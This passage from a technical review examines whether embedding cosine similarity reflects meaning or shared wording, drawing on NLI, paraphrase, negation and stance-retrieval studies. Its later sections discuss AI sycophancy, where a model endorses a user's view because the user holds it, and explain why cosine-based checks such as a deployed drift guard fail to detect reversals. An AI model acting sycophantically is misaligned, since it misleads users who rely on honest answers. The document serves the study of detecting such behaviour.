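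Current language models can use shortcuts when a benchmark contains them, but they can also work without them. The study did not test HANS or isolate word overlap, although it mentions overlap as a cue that might explain some of its results. Its findings don't apply to sentence encoders, which did poorly on the caption triplets of Rizwan and colleagues.

### Errors at both ends of the scale

HANS covers only pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, examined the full range of overlap. They trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on MNLI, tested them on another collection, SNLI, and grouped the test pairs by overlap. They measured overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise, so extra words in the premise don't lower it, as they would with Jaccard overlap. Non-entailments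 here include contradictions and neutral pairs.

| Overlap | BERT's accuracy on entailments | BERT's accuracy on non-entailments |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 0.8 to just under 1 | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 64.5% | 95.1% |
| Above 0 to 0.2 | 55.5% | 96.7% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% |

BERT predicted "entailment" almost regardless of meaning when word overlap was full. When overlap was low, it rarely predicted entailment where there was none, but it missed over 40% of the true entailments. In a typical difficult case, "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside", though the two sentences share no words. RoBERTa showed the same pattern, with lower error rates when overlap was low.

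Word overlap biases a model in both directions. Suppose a model adds up evidence from meaning and shared words, and answers "entailment" when the total passes a cut-off. Shared words push some pairs that aren't entailments over the cut-off, and a lack of shared words keeps some true entailments below it. Raising the cut-off would remove some of the false entailments but miss even more of the true ones. If a measure of agreement had this bias, it would count objections that reuse the user's words as agreement and miss agreement expressed in different words, and no cut-off could fix both errors.

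Attempts to remove the bias involved a similar trade-off. One method trains the main model together with a weak model that picks up superficial cues, so that the main model gains little by relying on the same cues. This raised BERT's accuracy on HANS non-entailments from 29% to 62% but lowered its accuracy on entailments from 98.5% to 72%. None of the three methods that Rajaee and colleagues tried reduced the errors at low overlap by much.

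The table also shows that BERT's accuracy on non-entailments rises from 13% at full overlap to 83% as soon as the hypothesis contains some words that the premise lacks. "Remote work makes teams less productive" shares five of its six words with the version with "more", so it belongs in the 0.8 group, where BERT did fairly well. This is probably because a cross-encoder can single out a new word, such as "less". HANS hypotheses contain no new words, so the answer depends only on word order and grammar. HANS is therefore a poor guide to one-word reversals. A cosine of mean-pooled embeddings may have more trouble with them than BERT did.

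Rajaee and colleagues also looked for the origin of the bias and found that BERT favored neither label before NLI training. A few training examples were enough to make it favor entailment, and balancing overlap across those examples partly prevented this. These results are consistent with McCoy and colleagues' view that the training pairs matter most. They are also compatible with the evidence that pretrained vectors contain information about word form, because a model can have that information without using it to choose a label.

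### PAWS and the order of words

"Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but describe trips in opposite directions. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) point out in *PAWS* that ordinary paraphrase data contains few such pairs. Of the 400,000 pairs of real questions in Quora Question Pairs, only about 1,000 have identical words, and 80% of those are paraphrases.

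"Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling" (PAWS) generates sentence pairs by swapping words or phrases of the same type, such as two place names, and keeps a result only if a language model rates it as fluent. Most swaps change the meaning, so PAWS gets paraphrases by translating sentences into German and back, keeping only results whose word-count cosine with the original is at least 0.9. Five people judged each generated pair. The dataset has 108,463 pairs, all with high word overlap.

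The table gives the accuracy of four models on ordinary Quora pairs, on PAWS pairs made from Quora questions, and on the same PAWS pairs after about 12,000 similar pairs were added to the training data.

| Model | How it compares two sentences | Quora | PAWS | PAWS, after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | cosine of two vectors built from words and word pairs | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
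| BiLSTM | cosine of two separate sentence embeddings | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| DIIN | word-by-word comparison across the sentences | 89.2% | 32.8% | 83.8% |
| BERT | reads both sentences together | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

The bag-of-words model scored 83% on the ordinary benchmark, only seven points below BERT, with almost no information about word order. The two models did about equally badly on PAWS. Around 31% of the Quora-based PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would score about 31%, and all four models scored close to that.

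The BiLSTM is the closest of these to a modern sentence encoder, because it embeds each sentence separately and calls a pair a paraphrase if the cosine is above 0.5. Training raised its accuracy to 57.6%, still below the roughly 69% it would get by always answering "not a paraphrase". DIIN did far better with only 590,000 parameters and without BERT's pretraining, which suggests that comparing words across the two sentences matters more than size. More data narrowed the gap. On a larger part of PAWS made from Wikipedia, the BiLSTM reached 80.8% after Zhang and colleagues first trained it on automatically labeled pairs, compared with 91.9% for BERT. Separate embeddings can therefore learn to reflect word order, but they seem to need much more training.

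PAWS keeps word overlap high for both paraphrases and non-paraphrases, so a model cannot score well just by counting shared words. But PAWS does not test whether a model recognizes paraphrases that share few words, where Rajaee and colleagues found the opposite error. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) covers such cases by collecting paraphrases with as little shared wording as possible.

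### Benchmarks of similarity ratings

Developers more often judge sentence encoders by semantic textual similarity benchmarks. For these, people rate how close each pair of sentences is in meaning, typically from 0 to 5, instead of giving a yes-or-no label. An encoder's score is the correlation between its cosine similarities and these ratings.

Plain wording does poorly on such a benchmark: edit distance reached only −0.25, against Sentence-BERT's 0.77. But it doesn't follow that the encoder has separated meaning from wording. Suppose a score is the sum of a part M that matches the human ratings perfectly and a part W that depends only on wording. If both have a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is r, the score's correlation with the ratings is

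corr(M + W, M) = (1 + r) / √(2 + 2r) = √((1 + r) / 2)

With r = 0.25, this comes to 0.79. A score that weighted wording and meaning equally could therefore do slightly better than Sentence-BERT did.

The correlation also averages over all pairs, so it can hide a complete failure on a rare kind. Imagine 100 pairs ranked from least to most similar. Five are reversals that people rank 48th to 52nd, since they share a topic but make opposite claims. An encoder ranks those five as the most similar of all and puts the other 95 in the right order. With d as the difference between the two ranks of a pair, the rank correlation is

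1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 12,720) / 999,900 = 0.92

The encoder gets every reversal wrong and still has an excellent benchmark score.

These ratings also don't measure agreement. A rater may reasonably give two opposing claims about the same restaurant a middling score because they share a topic. An encoder that reproduced the ratings perfectly would do the same, so its scores would not tell a user which texts took the same position.

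### Metrics for generated text

Developers of translation and summarization systems have long scored output by comparing it with human-written text. BERTScore and similar metrics, which compare embeddings, were meant to capture meaning better than word-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE.

Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, measured what drives these newer scores. They fitted a linear regression that predicts a metric's score for texts x and y from four kinds of similarity:

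metric(x, y) = α × semantic + β × syntactic + γ × lexical + δ × morphological + error

The semantic term comes from human ratings. The syntactic term compares the sentences' grammatical structures, the lexical term is the word-overlap score BLEU-1, and the morphological term reflects word forms such as tense. All variables are scaled to the same spread, so γ = 0.5 would mean that a one-standard-deviation rise in word overlap goes with a half-standard-deviation rise in the metric when the other three factors are held constant.

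For metrics that compare a translation with a human reference, the lexical coefficients ranged from 0.24 to 0.64 and the semantic ones from 0.19 to 0.48. On a benchmark of similarity ratings, the lexical coefficients ranged from 0.14 to 0.67 and the semantic ones from 0.12 to 0.76, excluding an encoder trained on that benchmark. Every metric responded to meaning, but shared words also raised the scores of texts that people rated the same. This effect was strongest for BERTScore and MoverScore, which match individual tokens. For metrics based on whole-sentence embeddings, the syntactic coefficients were around zero.

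The coefficients may overstate the problem somewhat. Human ratings are a noisy measure of meaning, so the regression may attribute to word overlap some real similarities that the raters missed. The regression also left a quarter to more than half of the variation in the translation scores unexplained.

In a more direct test, Rizwan and colleagues took articles from a summarization benchmark and had a language model write a distractor for each one, a text full of matching words that did not summarize the article. BERTScore rated the distractor at least as high as the real summary in 64% of cases, and distractors averaged 0.691, compared with 0.649 for real summaries. The distractors were designed to cause this error, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. Still, a metric that measured meaning should have scored the real summary higher nearly every time.

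BARTScore made the same mistake in 20% of cases. It uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text instead of comparing embeddings, which evidently helps. But a language model can also assign high probability to each phrase in a text that reuses an article's words, even when the text as a whole is not a summary.

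## Are embeddings blind to negation, or is the comparison confounded?

Most of the models that failed on HANS read both sentences together. A simpler test works for sentence encoders, which embed each sentence separately: add "not" to a sentence and measure how far the cosine between the two versions falls below 1. It usually falls very little, and many researchers have concluded that embeddings are blind to negation. But a cosine is high or low only relative to another cosine, and much of this research takes the other cosine from a text that shares far fewer words with the original than the negated version does.

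### The case for blindness

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) used all-mpnet-base-v2, a popular general-purpose encoder often called MPNet, to compare "Global warming is real" with three other sentences. The Jaccard overlaps come from counting the words.

| Sentence | Cosine | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| "Global warming is a hoax" | 0.81 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
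| "There is no doubt that global warming is real" | 0.78 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| "There is not enough evidence to claim that global warming is real" | 0.72 | 4/11 = 0.36 |

The flat denial scores highest. It has the same Jaccard overlap as the emphatic agreement, so overlap can't explain why it scores higher, but the sentences also differ in length.

The third sentence is close to a hedge, which expresses uncertainty about a claim without denying it. Truong and colleagues tested hedging more systematically with biomedical statements that people had altered. The cosine between the original and altered statements should have been highest when people only added a hedge, lower when they wrote that there was no evidence, and lowest when they negated the original. The rank correlation between MPNet's cosines and this order was only 0.16.

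They also used NevIR, a search benchmark in which each item has two contrasting queries and two documents, one relevant to each query. An encoder passes an item only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Random guessing would pass 25% of items, and MPNet passed 8.1%. An encoder that ignored negation would tend to rank the same document first for both queries, get one of them wrong, and score close to zero. MPNet's score therefore looks like real insensitivity to negation.

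Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested newer encoders. In one example, people rated the similarity of "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96 out of 1. Eight of nine encoders placed the first sentence closer to its negation than to this near-paraphrase, and the ninth placed it equally close to both. On a larger set, Cao checked how often encoders scored a sentence as more similar to its negation than to a partner sentence that people had rated.

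| Human rating of the partner | How often the negation scored higher |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 (dissimilar) | 99% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 (roughly similar) | 52% |
| 0.8 to 1 (very similar) | 23% |

Cao concludes that the encoders lack negation awareness and treat a sentence and its negation as roughly similar.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SONAR, a multilingual encoder. The original was a long sentence saying that funding "may be available" for certain grants. Changing this phrase to "may not be available" gave a higher cosine with the original (0.98) than changing it to "may very well be available" (0.96).

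### Unequal edits

The SONAR example is weaker than it looks because the negation adds one word to a 44-word sentence, while the affirmative edit adds two. Cosines based on plain word counts would fall in the same order as SONAR's, at √(54/55) = 0.99 for the negation and √(54/56) = 0.98 for the affirmative edit. A high cosine is also reasonable because "may be available" and "may not be available" don't contradict each other, as both mean that the funding is uncertain.

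Cao's table has a similar problem. The 99% in the first row isn't really an error, because "the horse is not white" is more closely related to "the horse is white" than an unrelated sentence is. The last row is the fairest test of negation, and there the encoders rated the paraphrase as more similar than the negation 77% of the time, even though a paraphrase usually changes more of the sentence than the negation tool, which only adds or deletes a negation. A score based only on shared words would probably have given the negation the higher similarity in most cases.

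In *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025) altered short descriptions of programming tasks by substituting synonyms, adding or removing a negation, or substituting antonyms. Their comparison includes a word-count score, which shows how unequal such edits can be. The table gives average similarities to the original descriptions. The first column is the word-count score, which gives rare words more weight.

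| Edit | Word counts | MPNet | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Negation | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Antonyms | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Nikiema and colleagues interpret the high scores for negations and antonyms as a systematic failure. The scores are too high if opposites should score near zero. But both encoders scored the synonym versions above the antonym versions, even though the synonym versions share far fewer words with the originals. MPNet's only ordering error was to score negations above synonyms, and the OpenAI encoder scored the two about the same.

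### Edits of similar size

A fairer test compares an edit that reverses a sentence's meaning with an edit of about the same size that preserves it. Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) built one in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, using 1,000 sentences from Reddit comments. They made separate versions of each sentence by replacing the same word with a synonym, an antonym, a typo and a random word, and two more by negating the sentence in different ways. For example, the last word of "And that is why it is (or was) illegal" became "illegitimate" in the synonym version and "legal" in the antonym version. They also adjusted each encoder's scores for its average cosine between random sentences, which corrects for crowding.

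The results for 60 encoders varied widely, and Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the variation to the training data:

- Encoders that learned only from questions paired with answers barely reacted to negation. This makes sense, because a negated answer still answers the question.
- Encoders that learned from paraphrase collections containing NLI data reacted strongly to negations and antonyms, apart from one very small model. In NLI data, contradictions serve as hard negatives.
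- Encoders that learned from all available pairs, 1.17 billion in total, mostly scored a negation as closer to the original than a synonym version. NLI data made up only 0.24% of these pairs.

MPNet belongs to the last group, so some of the most striking evidence for blindness comes from an encoder whose training did little to make it sensitive to negation. Cao found a similar gap on SemAntoNeg, a benchmark where the encoder must pick which of three sentences is a paraphrase of another. The right answer replaces a word with its antonym and also adds or removes a negation, so choosing the sentence with the most shared words doesn't work. Random guessing would score 33%. MPNet scored 31%, eight newer encoders averaged 59%, and a much larger one, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, scored 82%.

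Standard benchmarks can hide this difference. Chiang and colleagues found two encoders with average scores of 81.07 and 81.12 on the usual similarity ratings, but only one gave negated sentences very high similarity.

In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) tested both small edits and free paraphrases. They had a language model write the sentences, then computed the average angle between the embeddings of the originals and those of their altered versions. A larger angle means a lower cosine, with 18° corresponding to 0.95 and 43° to 0.73. The table shows four of their seven models.

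| Model | Synonym | Antonym | Negation | Free paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 18.1° | 27.2° | 38.5° | 42.6° |
| SimCSE | 9.4° | 21.0° | 26.8° | 26.2° |
| Llama 3 | 12.4° | 17.0° | 21.8° | 27.2° |
| OpenELM | 8.6° | 9.9° | 13.0° | 20.1° |

In all seven models, an antonym moved the embedding further than a synonym did, so the models responded to the change in meaning. But in six of the seven, a paraphrase moved the embedding further than a negation did. A researcher who compared only paraphrases with negations would conclude that the models were blind to negation.

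Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, equalized the edits more strictly by inserting either "not" or an article, such as "the", at a random point in a sentence. They then measured how much the cosines for the two edits overlapped, where 0 means complete separation and 1 means none. On English survey questions, LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, had an overlap of 0.35. Weighted word counts also partly separated the edits, with an overlap of 0.45, even though they contain no information about meaning. This is presumably because "not" is rarer than "the" and so gets more weight. Separating the two edits is therefore weak evidence that an encoder captures the meaning of "not".

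Keuren and colleagues found almost no separation for MPNet, but that result is hard to trust. Many of the MPNet cosines were close to −1 after a single inserted word, whereas Nikiema and colleagues measured an average of 0.88 for negations. A fault in the setup seems more likely than a real effect that large.

### Frias's two-by-two test

Frias argues that test sets end up with unequal word overlap because of how people write. His reversals and full rewrites, with overlaps of about 0.72 and 0.06 respectively, are typical of what writers produce. Adding "not", changing "must" to "should", and altering a quantity are all similarly small edits. Someone who collects natural examples of reversals and restatements will therefore unintentionally confound meaning with word overlap.

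The size of the gap depends on who writes the texts and for what purpose. In two other collections Frias used, faithful rewrites had overlaps of 0.11 to 0.50 and 0.06 to 0.79 with their originals. Some faithful rewrites change only a few words, and people can also disagree with a text without reusing its wording.

To separate meaning from wording, Frias used a matched-pair design in which each original text is paired with four variants, covering every combination of same or opposite decision and high or low word overlap. The four replies to "remote work makes teams more productive" form a set of this kind. One of his two tasks concerns whether two hypotheses are really distinct, and the other whether a constraint survives a rewrite. Each task has 10 originals, which gives 10 pairs of each kind per task and 80 pairs in total. He matched the overlaps without running any encoder, so no encoder's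 scores could influence which texts he chose.

He then tested nine encoder configurations on two tasks, for 18 combinations. Pairs with the same decision are the positive cases for the AUROC, except in the last row, where the decision is held constant and high-overlap pairs are the positives.

| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Naive: low-overlap restatements against high-overlap reversals | exactly 0.000 in 13 of 18 combinations, at most 0.040 in the rest |
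| Matched: same against opposite decisions at equal overlap | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| Matched, high overlap only, best two encoders | 0.79 to 0.90 |
| Control: high against low overlap | 0.975 to 1.000 |

The naive comparison pairs each of 10 restatements with each of 10 reversals, giving 100 pairs. An AUROC of 0.000 means the reversal scored higher in every pair. This is unlikely to be luck, even with so few texts. If the scores were unrelated to the labels, swapping the labels within each of the 10 originals would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely arrangements. Only two of these would separate the groups perfectly, one in each direction, so the probability of perfect separation by chance is about 0.002.

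In the matched comparison, the median AUROC was about 0.73 or 0.74 on each task, but scores varied widely between encoders. BGE and mxbai were the two best at distinguishing reversals from high-overlap paraphrases. The configuration from the deployed drift guard that Frias audited scored 0.535 and 0.440, no better than chance. That configuration shortens each embedding to 256 numbers. Full-length embeddings with a different instruction prefix scored 0.490 and 0.550, so the shortening alone doesn't explain the failure.

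### Why both results can be true

The same encoder can rank every pair wrongly in one test and most pairs correctly in another. The imaginary encoder from earlier, whose wording part was three times as long as its stance part, is an example. It always scored agreement higher than contradiction when wording was held equal, so its matched AUROC is 1. But it gave 0.8 to a contradiction in identical words and only 0.4 to an agreement in partly shared words, so its AUROC on a naive comparison of those two is 0.

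An AUROC of 0 on the naive comparison shows only that wording affects the similarity score more than meaning does. An encoder that ignored meaning would also get 0, so the result does not show whether an encoder is sensitive to meaning.

Frias's measurements show this pattern, with more noise. When he compared reversals with full restatements, the restatement moved the embedding further in all 180 cases (20 originals in each of nine configurations), by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. At equal overlap, the reversal moved it further on average in 29 of 36 comparisons.

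No single cut-off would solve the problem, because the imaginary encoder would need one of about 0.9 for identical wording and 0.3 for partly shared wording. In Frias's data, the best cut-off differed between the two overlap levels by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median difference of 0.26.

The naive comparison is confounded as a test of what encoders represent, but it can be a realistic test of how the score will perform. If the reversals a system must catch are one-word edits and the harmless rewrites use new words, the raw score will rank them in the wrong order, even if the same encoder would do better on matched pairs. The matched test is still useful for identifying encoders that have some information about the decision, which a better method might recover.

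An embedding can also encode negation even if negation has little effect on the cosine. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (2026) reports this pattern for positive and negative sentiment, a related kind of polarity. A linear classifier could read polarity from embeddings with up to 91.3% accuracy, but the average cosine was only 0.003 to 0.064 higher for pairs with the same polarity than for pairs with opposite polarity. Differences in topic or wording can easily outweigh such a small gap. "Blind" is therefore a poor description of many embeddings, although it can be a fair description of the cosine between them.

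### How the confound misled its investigator

This mistake is easy to make, and Frias made it himself when he briefly treated the 180 out of 180 result as a headline finding about how encoders represent reversals. The comparison controlled for topic, because each reversal and restatement shared the same original, but it didn't control for shared words. The reversals kept most of the original's words, while the restatements kept almost none. Frias had built the corpus to expose this imbalance. He also had to drop a second claim, about the relative size of the embedding shifts, which relied on the same comparison.

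He found both errors through an adversarial review that used language-model agents and scoring rules he had fixed in advance. Most of his predictions about which claims would survive were wrong.

An earlier attempt to write a balanced corpus by hand had also failed. At one overlap level, where the two classes should have matched, their average overlaps were 0.721 and 0.520. He solved this by generating variants of each original and matching their overlap. Trying to balance a test by hand is evidently not enough to separate wording from meaning, so anyone who writes one should measure the overlap in each group before looking at the encoder's scores.

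### How strong is the evidence?

The naive inversion is the best-supported part of the study. It appeared in all 18 combinations, and Frias found the same pattern in collections he already had. One, with eight pairs on each side, gave an AUROC of 0.000. Another, with 30 altered instructions and 10 faithful ones, gave 0.267, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.110 to 0.438. Two smaller collections also had AUROCs below 0.5, but their intervals included 0.5, the level expected by chance.

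The matched results are much less precise. With 10 pairs on each side, the standard error of the AUROC of a random score is about

√((10 + 10 + 1) / (12 × 10 × 10)) = 0.13

if the pairs are independent. A useless encoder would therefore often score anywhere from 0.24 to 0.76. The 0.79 to 0.90 of the best two encoders lies outside that range, but Frias picked them out of nine configurations after seeing the results, so they would probably do somewhat worse on new texts. It helps that the same two did well on both tasks. Across all the high-overlap comparisons between reversals and paraphrases, 8 of 18 had confidence intervals entirely above 0.5. The nine configurations also come from only seven models, so they are not nine independent tests.

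Edits with equal Jaccard overlap may not be equally important. Replacing a verb may move an embedding further than replacing a minor word, regardless of how the meaning changes. The synonym and antonym sentences in HEROS avoid this problem because both replace the same word in the original sentence.

The texts are also narrow in range. One language model generated them under one person's direction, in the style of short software and clinical instructions, and a single annotator labeled them. No independent group has repeated the study. HEROS and the experiment by Mahajan and colleagues support the finding that many encoders respond to reversals when the edits being compared are similar in size. But their edits are small, so they only cover pairs with high word overlap. There is much less evidence that encoders can tell agreement from opposition when both are worded differently from the original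 text, as a chatbot's reply to a user often will be.

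## Does similarity between prompt and response show agreement?

Suppose a user writes, "The city should close Main Street to cars." A reply can resemble this message because it has the same topic, repeats the same words or takes the same side. The cosine between the two texts combines all three in one number.

### Topic, echo, stance and sycophancy

Suppose a user asks a model whether it agrees that the city should close Main Street to cars. A reply that lists the street's shops and bus lines is on topic but gives no opinion. The reply "You're asking whether the city should close Main Street to cars" repeats nearly the whole message, also without giving an opinion. "Yes, people on foot would be safer" expresses agreement, mostly in new words.

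Sycophancy is harder to detect, because it depends on what the model would have told someone else. Suppose a user wants to close Main Street to cars, and two models both reply, "Yes, people on foot would be safer." The first would say this to anyone, but the second would have told a user who wanted to keep the cars that closing the street was a bad idea, so only the second is sycophantic. The prompt and reply are the same for both models, so any score computed from them is also the same, even with a better encoder.

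*SWAY* (2026) treats sycophancy as a causal claim and tests whether the model would still agree if the user's premise were the opposite. Its score is near zero when reversing the premise makes no difference. *BASIL* (2025) adds a control by presenting a belief in the abstract, then as a third party's, then as the user's own. A model might reasonably treat anyone's opinion as weak evidence, so comparing the last two versions isolates the effect of the user holding the belief.

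Another approach is to check whether the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which a model validates a claim it should have corrected or qualified. This definition and *SWAY* can give different results. A model that has learned a common myth will endorse it to every user, which is inappropriate agreement but not a response to the user's opinion. A single cosine similarity doesn't show whether the model is responding to the user's opinion or whether the claim is true.

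Topic alone can change cosine similarity a lot. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) followed comments in two political forums on Reddit for 366 weeks. For each week, it used the main direction of variation in the comments' embeddings to represent the shared news agenda. This agenda direction explained 78% of the weekly variation in similarity between threads in the liberal forum and 44% in the conservative one. Similarity rose around major political events, but the rise disappeared when the researchers removed the agenda direction. That direction might also reflect shared opinions or phrases, so these figures may overstate the effect of topic.

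### How well cosine predicts people's agreement

In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tested whether people agree with texts that resemble their own. They used 11 datasets from online deliberations, in which 1,462 participants wrote opinions and rated other statements. In the datasets with agree-or-disagree votes, they sorted statements into fifths by cosine similarity to the participant's own text. Approval was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the closest fifth than in the farthest.

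They also checked how often the cosine was higher for a statement a participant preferred than for one they liked less. Guessing would be right half the time. For a harder test, they had GPT-4o rewrite participants' opinions to make 875 sets of texts. Each set included one text that expressed the same opinion in different words and one that expressed the opposite opinion in the original words.

| Encoder | Natural statements | Rewritten statements |
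|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| E5-large | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| MPNet | 57.8% | 8.2% |

In one set, the participant thought that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. With Sentence-T5-XL, this statement had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with a version that reversed both views by using "illegal" and "a place", and 0.82 with a paraphrase that called for secular legislation.

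The results don't require Blair and colleagues' conclusion that the signal in natural data comes almost entirely from wording and style that happen to correlate with people's preferences. The same gap between the columns could also arise with no correlation between wording and preference. Suppose stance always adds 0.05 in favor of the preferred statement, while wording adds an amount spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2, regardless of preference. The preferred statement then scores higher whenever wording adds more than −0.05, which happens 62.5% of the time. If rewriting fixes the wording term at −0.1, the preferred statement never scores higher.

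The rewritten sets have the same imbalance as Frias's naive comparison, so they can't show that stance has no effect. But even the natural results are too weak for judging individual replies, because an encoder that chooses correctly between two statements 58–65% of the time will often be wrong about whether a single reply agrees.

### Retrieving arguments by stance

Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested whether an encoder does better when the query says which stance to look for. Each query joins an instruction, such as "Find statements rejecting", to a claim. The encoder embeds the query and all the available arguments, then ranks the arguments by cosine. Every argument belongs to one of four types:

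| Type | Concerns the claim | Has the requested stance |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | yes | yes |
| Hard negative | yes | no |
| Semi-hard negative | no | yes |
| Easy negative | no | no |

Sparacino and colleagues examine the top R results for a query with R positives. The stance error is the share of those results that are hard negatives, such as arguments against a claim when the query is for arguments supporting it.

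They fine-tuned three encoders on arguments about 283 claims, using contrastive training and hard negatives. They then tested the encoders on 71 other claims from the same collection, with instructions that had not appeared in training. The table also gives the share of semi-hard negatives on a separate set of arguments written by GPT-5.

| Encoder | Stance error before training | Stance error after | Semi-hard negatives before | Semi-hard negatives after |
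|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Large | 38.1% | 8.8% | 12.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructor-XL | 45.9% | 9.4% | 7.5% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 39.7% | 2.0% | 5.6% | 12.9% |

The 71 claims had about as many supporting arguments (295) as attacking ones (303). An encoder that always found the right topic but ignored stance would therefore have a stance error of around 50%. Before training, Qwen3-Embedding-8B did only somewhat better, even though the query stated the stance.

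These errors also occur with ordinary pairs of opposing arguments, not just near-copies like the "legal" and "illegal" pair. The ordinary pairs had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.09, so a shared topic seems to be enough to make an argument for the wrong side score highly.

To see which parts of the query mattered, Sparacino and colleagues deleted one word w at a time and measured the change in cosine with a document D:

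Δ_w = cos(query without w, D) − cos(query, D)

Relative claim sensitivity is the sum of the absolute changes for words in the claim, divided by the sum for all words in the query. Relative instruction sensitivity is the same fraction for words in the instruction. Directional impact is the average signed change for stance words such as "supporting". Deleting such a word should bring the query closer to a hard negative, giving a positive value, and move it away from a positive argument, giving a negative value.

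For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the directional impact on hard negatives rose from only 0.036 before training to 0.238 after. For positives it was −0.199 after training, so the stance words now had an effect in the right direction. Claim sensitivity fell from 75% to 64%. This measure doesn't adjust for length, so a query with 4 instruction words and 12 claim words would score 75% if each word mattered equally. The 75% therefore isn't strong evidence that the encoder neglected the instruction. The fall is more informative, because the queries were the same before and after training. Deleting a word can also break the grammar, as Sparacino and colleagues acknowledge.

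They call the side effect of training topical collapse. The encoder learned to match the requested stance but became worse at matching the topic, so it returned more arguments about other claims. They attribute this to the training examples, in which the positive and its hard negative always concerned the same claim. The encoder could not use topic to tell those two texts apart, although it could still use topic to tell the positive from the other arguments in the batch. "Collapse" is a strong word for this, because Qwen's share of correct results on the GPT-5 arguments still rose from 63% to 85%.

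A more varied training set helped the largest encoder, Qwen. Sparacino and colleagues used equal numbers of hard, semi-hard and easy negatives, then replaced half of the hard negatives with synthetic ones. A language model wrote these by keeping an argument's facts and most of its wording but denying that the facts supported the claim. On a larger test of 750 claims, Qwen's share of semi-hard negatives fell from 11.7% to 7.8%. The smaller encoders improved on topic but lost much of what they had learned about stance. For example, Instructor-XL's stance error rose from 17.5% to 31.4% with the balanced negatives alone.

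The researchers also tried combining the cosine with BM25, a standard search score based on shared words. Giving BM25 more weight reduced off-topic results in some cases but raised the stance error for all three encoders. On the 71 claims, a BM25 weight of 20% raised Qwen's stance error from 2.3% to 4.4%. This is fairly direct evidence that rewarding shared words makes it harder to tell support from opposition.

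Sparacino and colleagues also added a reranker, a cross-encoder that reorders the results of a first search. Because it reads the query and each result together, it could in principle compare the requested stance with the actual one. But the off-the-shelf Qwen3-Reranker-8B lowered the untrained encoder's stance error only from 39.7% to 38.5%. The error fell from 36% to 31% when the query asked for support but rose from 43% to 47% when it asked for attacks. When applied after the fine-tuned encoder, the reranker raised the stance error from 2% to 35%, because it replaced a good ranking with its own. Sparacino and colleagues attribute the reranker's errors to word associations from its original training, though they did not test this. Reading both texts together evidently isn't enough if a model has learned to judge relevance instead of stance.

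The study tests retrieval, so it's only indirect evidence about scoring replies. A plain prompt-response cosine is computed without any instruction about stance, and a chatbot's reply may concede one point and dispute another. The low error after training was also measured by ranking arguments, so it doesn't show that a cut-off would separate agreement from disagreement. An untrained cosine would probably do no better on replies, and a trained one might do well, but someone would have to test both.

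Researchers have trained encoders on stance. Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *STANCY*, trained BERT to give supporting opinions a high cosine with a claim and opposing ones a low cosine. Their system combined this cosine with a joint encoding of both texts and reached an F1 score of 80, compared with 91 for people. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) used a stance-trained encoder to score how strongly messages written by language models supported the claim that humans cause climate change. The scores correlated moderately with the researchers' own ratings but were noisier for skeptical messages, so such a measure could be least reliable for the disagreement that a sycophancy study needs to detect.

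### Similarity to the preceding turn

Researchers who study convergence ask whether speakers adopt each other's language. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* used 707 human conversations in which language models had replaced one speaker's turns. The preceding turn was always human, so the study could compare a model's reply with what a person had said at the same point.

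Replies from all 16 models were more similar to the preceding turn than people's replies were, on both weighted word counts and sentence embeddings. The models' average cosine similarities were higher than the human averages by 0.036 to 0.083 for word counts and by 0.018 to 0.104 for embeddings.

Instruction tuning raised embedding similarity in all eight pairs of models but raised word similarity in only four. For Gemma-3-4B, the gap with humans fell from 0.060 to 0.036 in word similarity but grew from 0.035 to 0.067 in embedding similarity. So the embedding score measured more than repeated words. It may have reflected closer attention to the topic or more use of related words.

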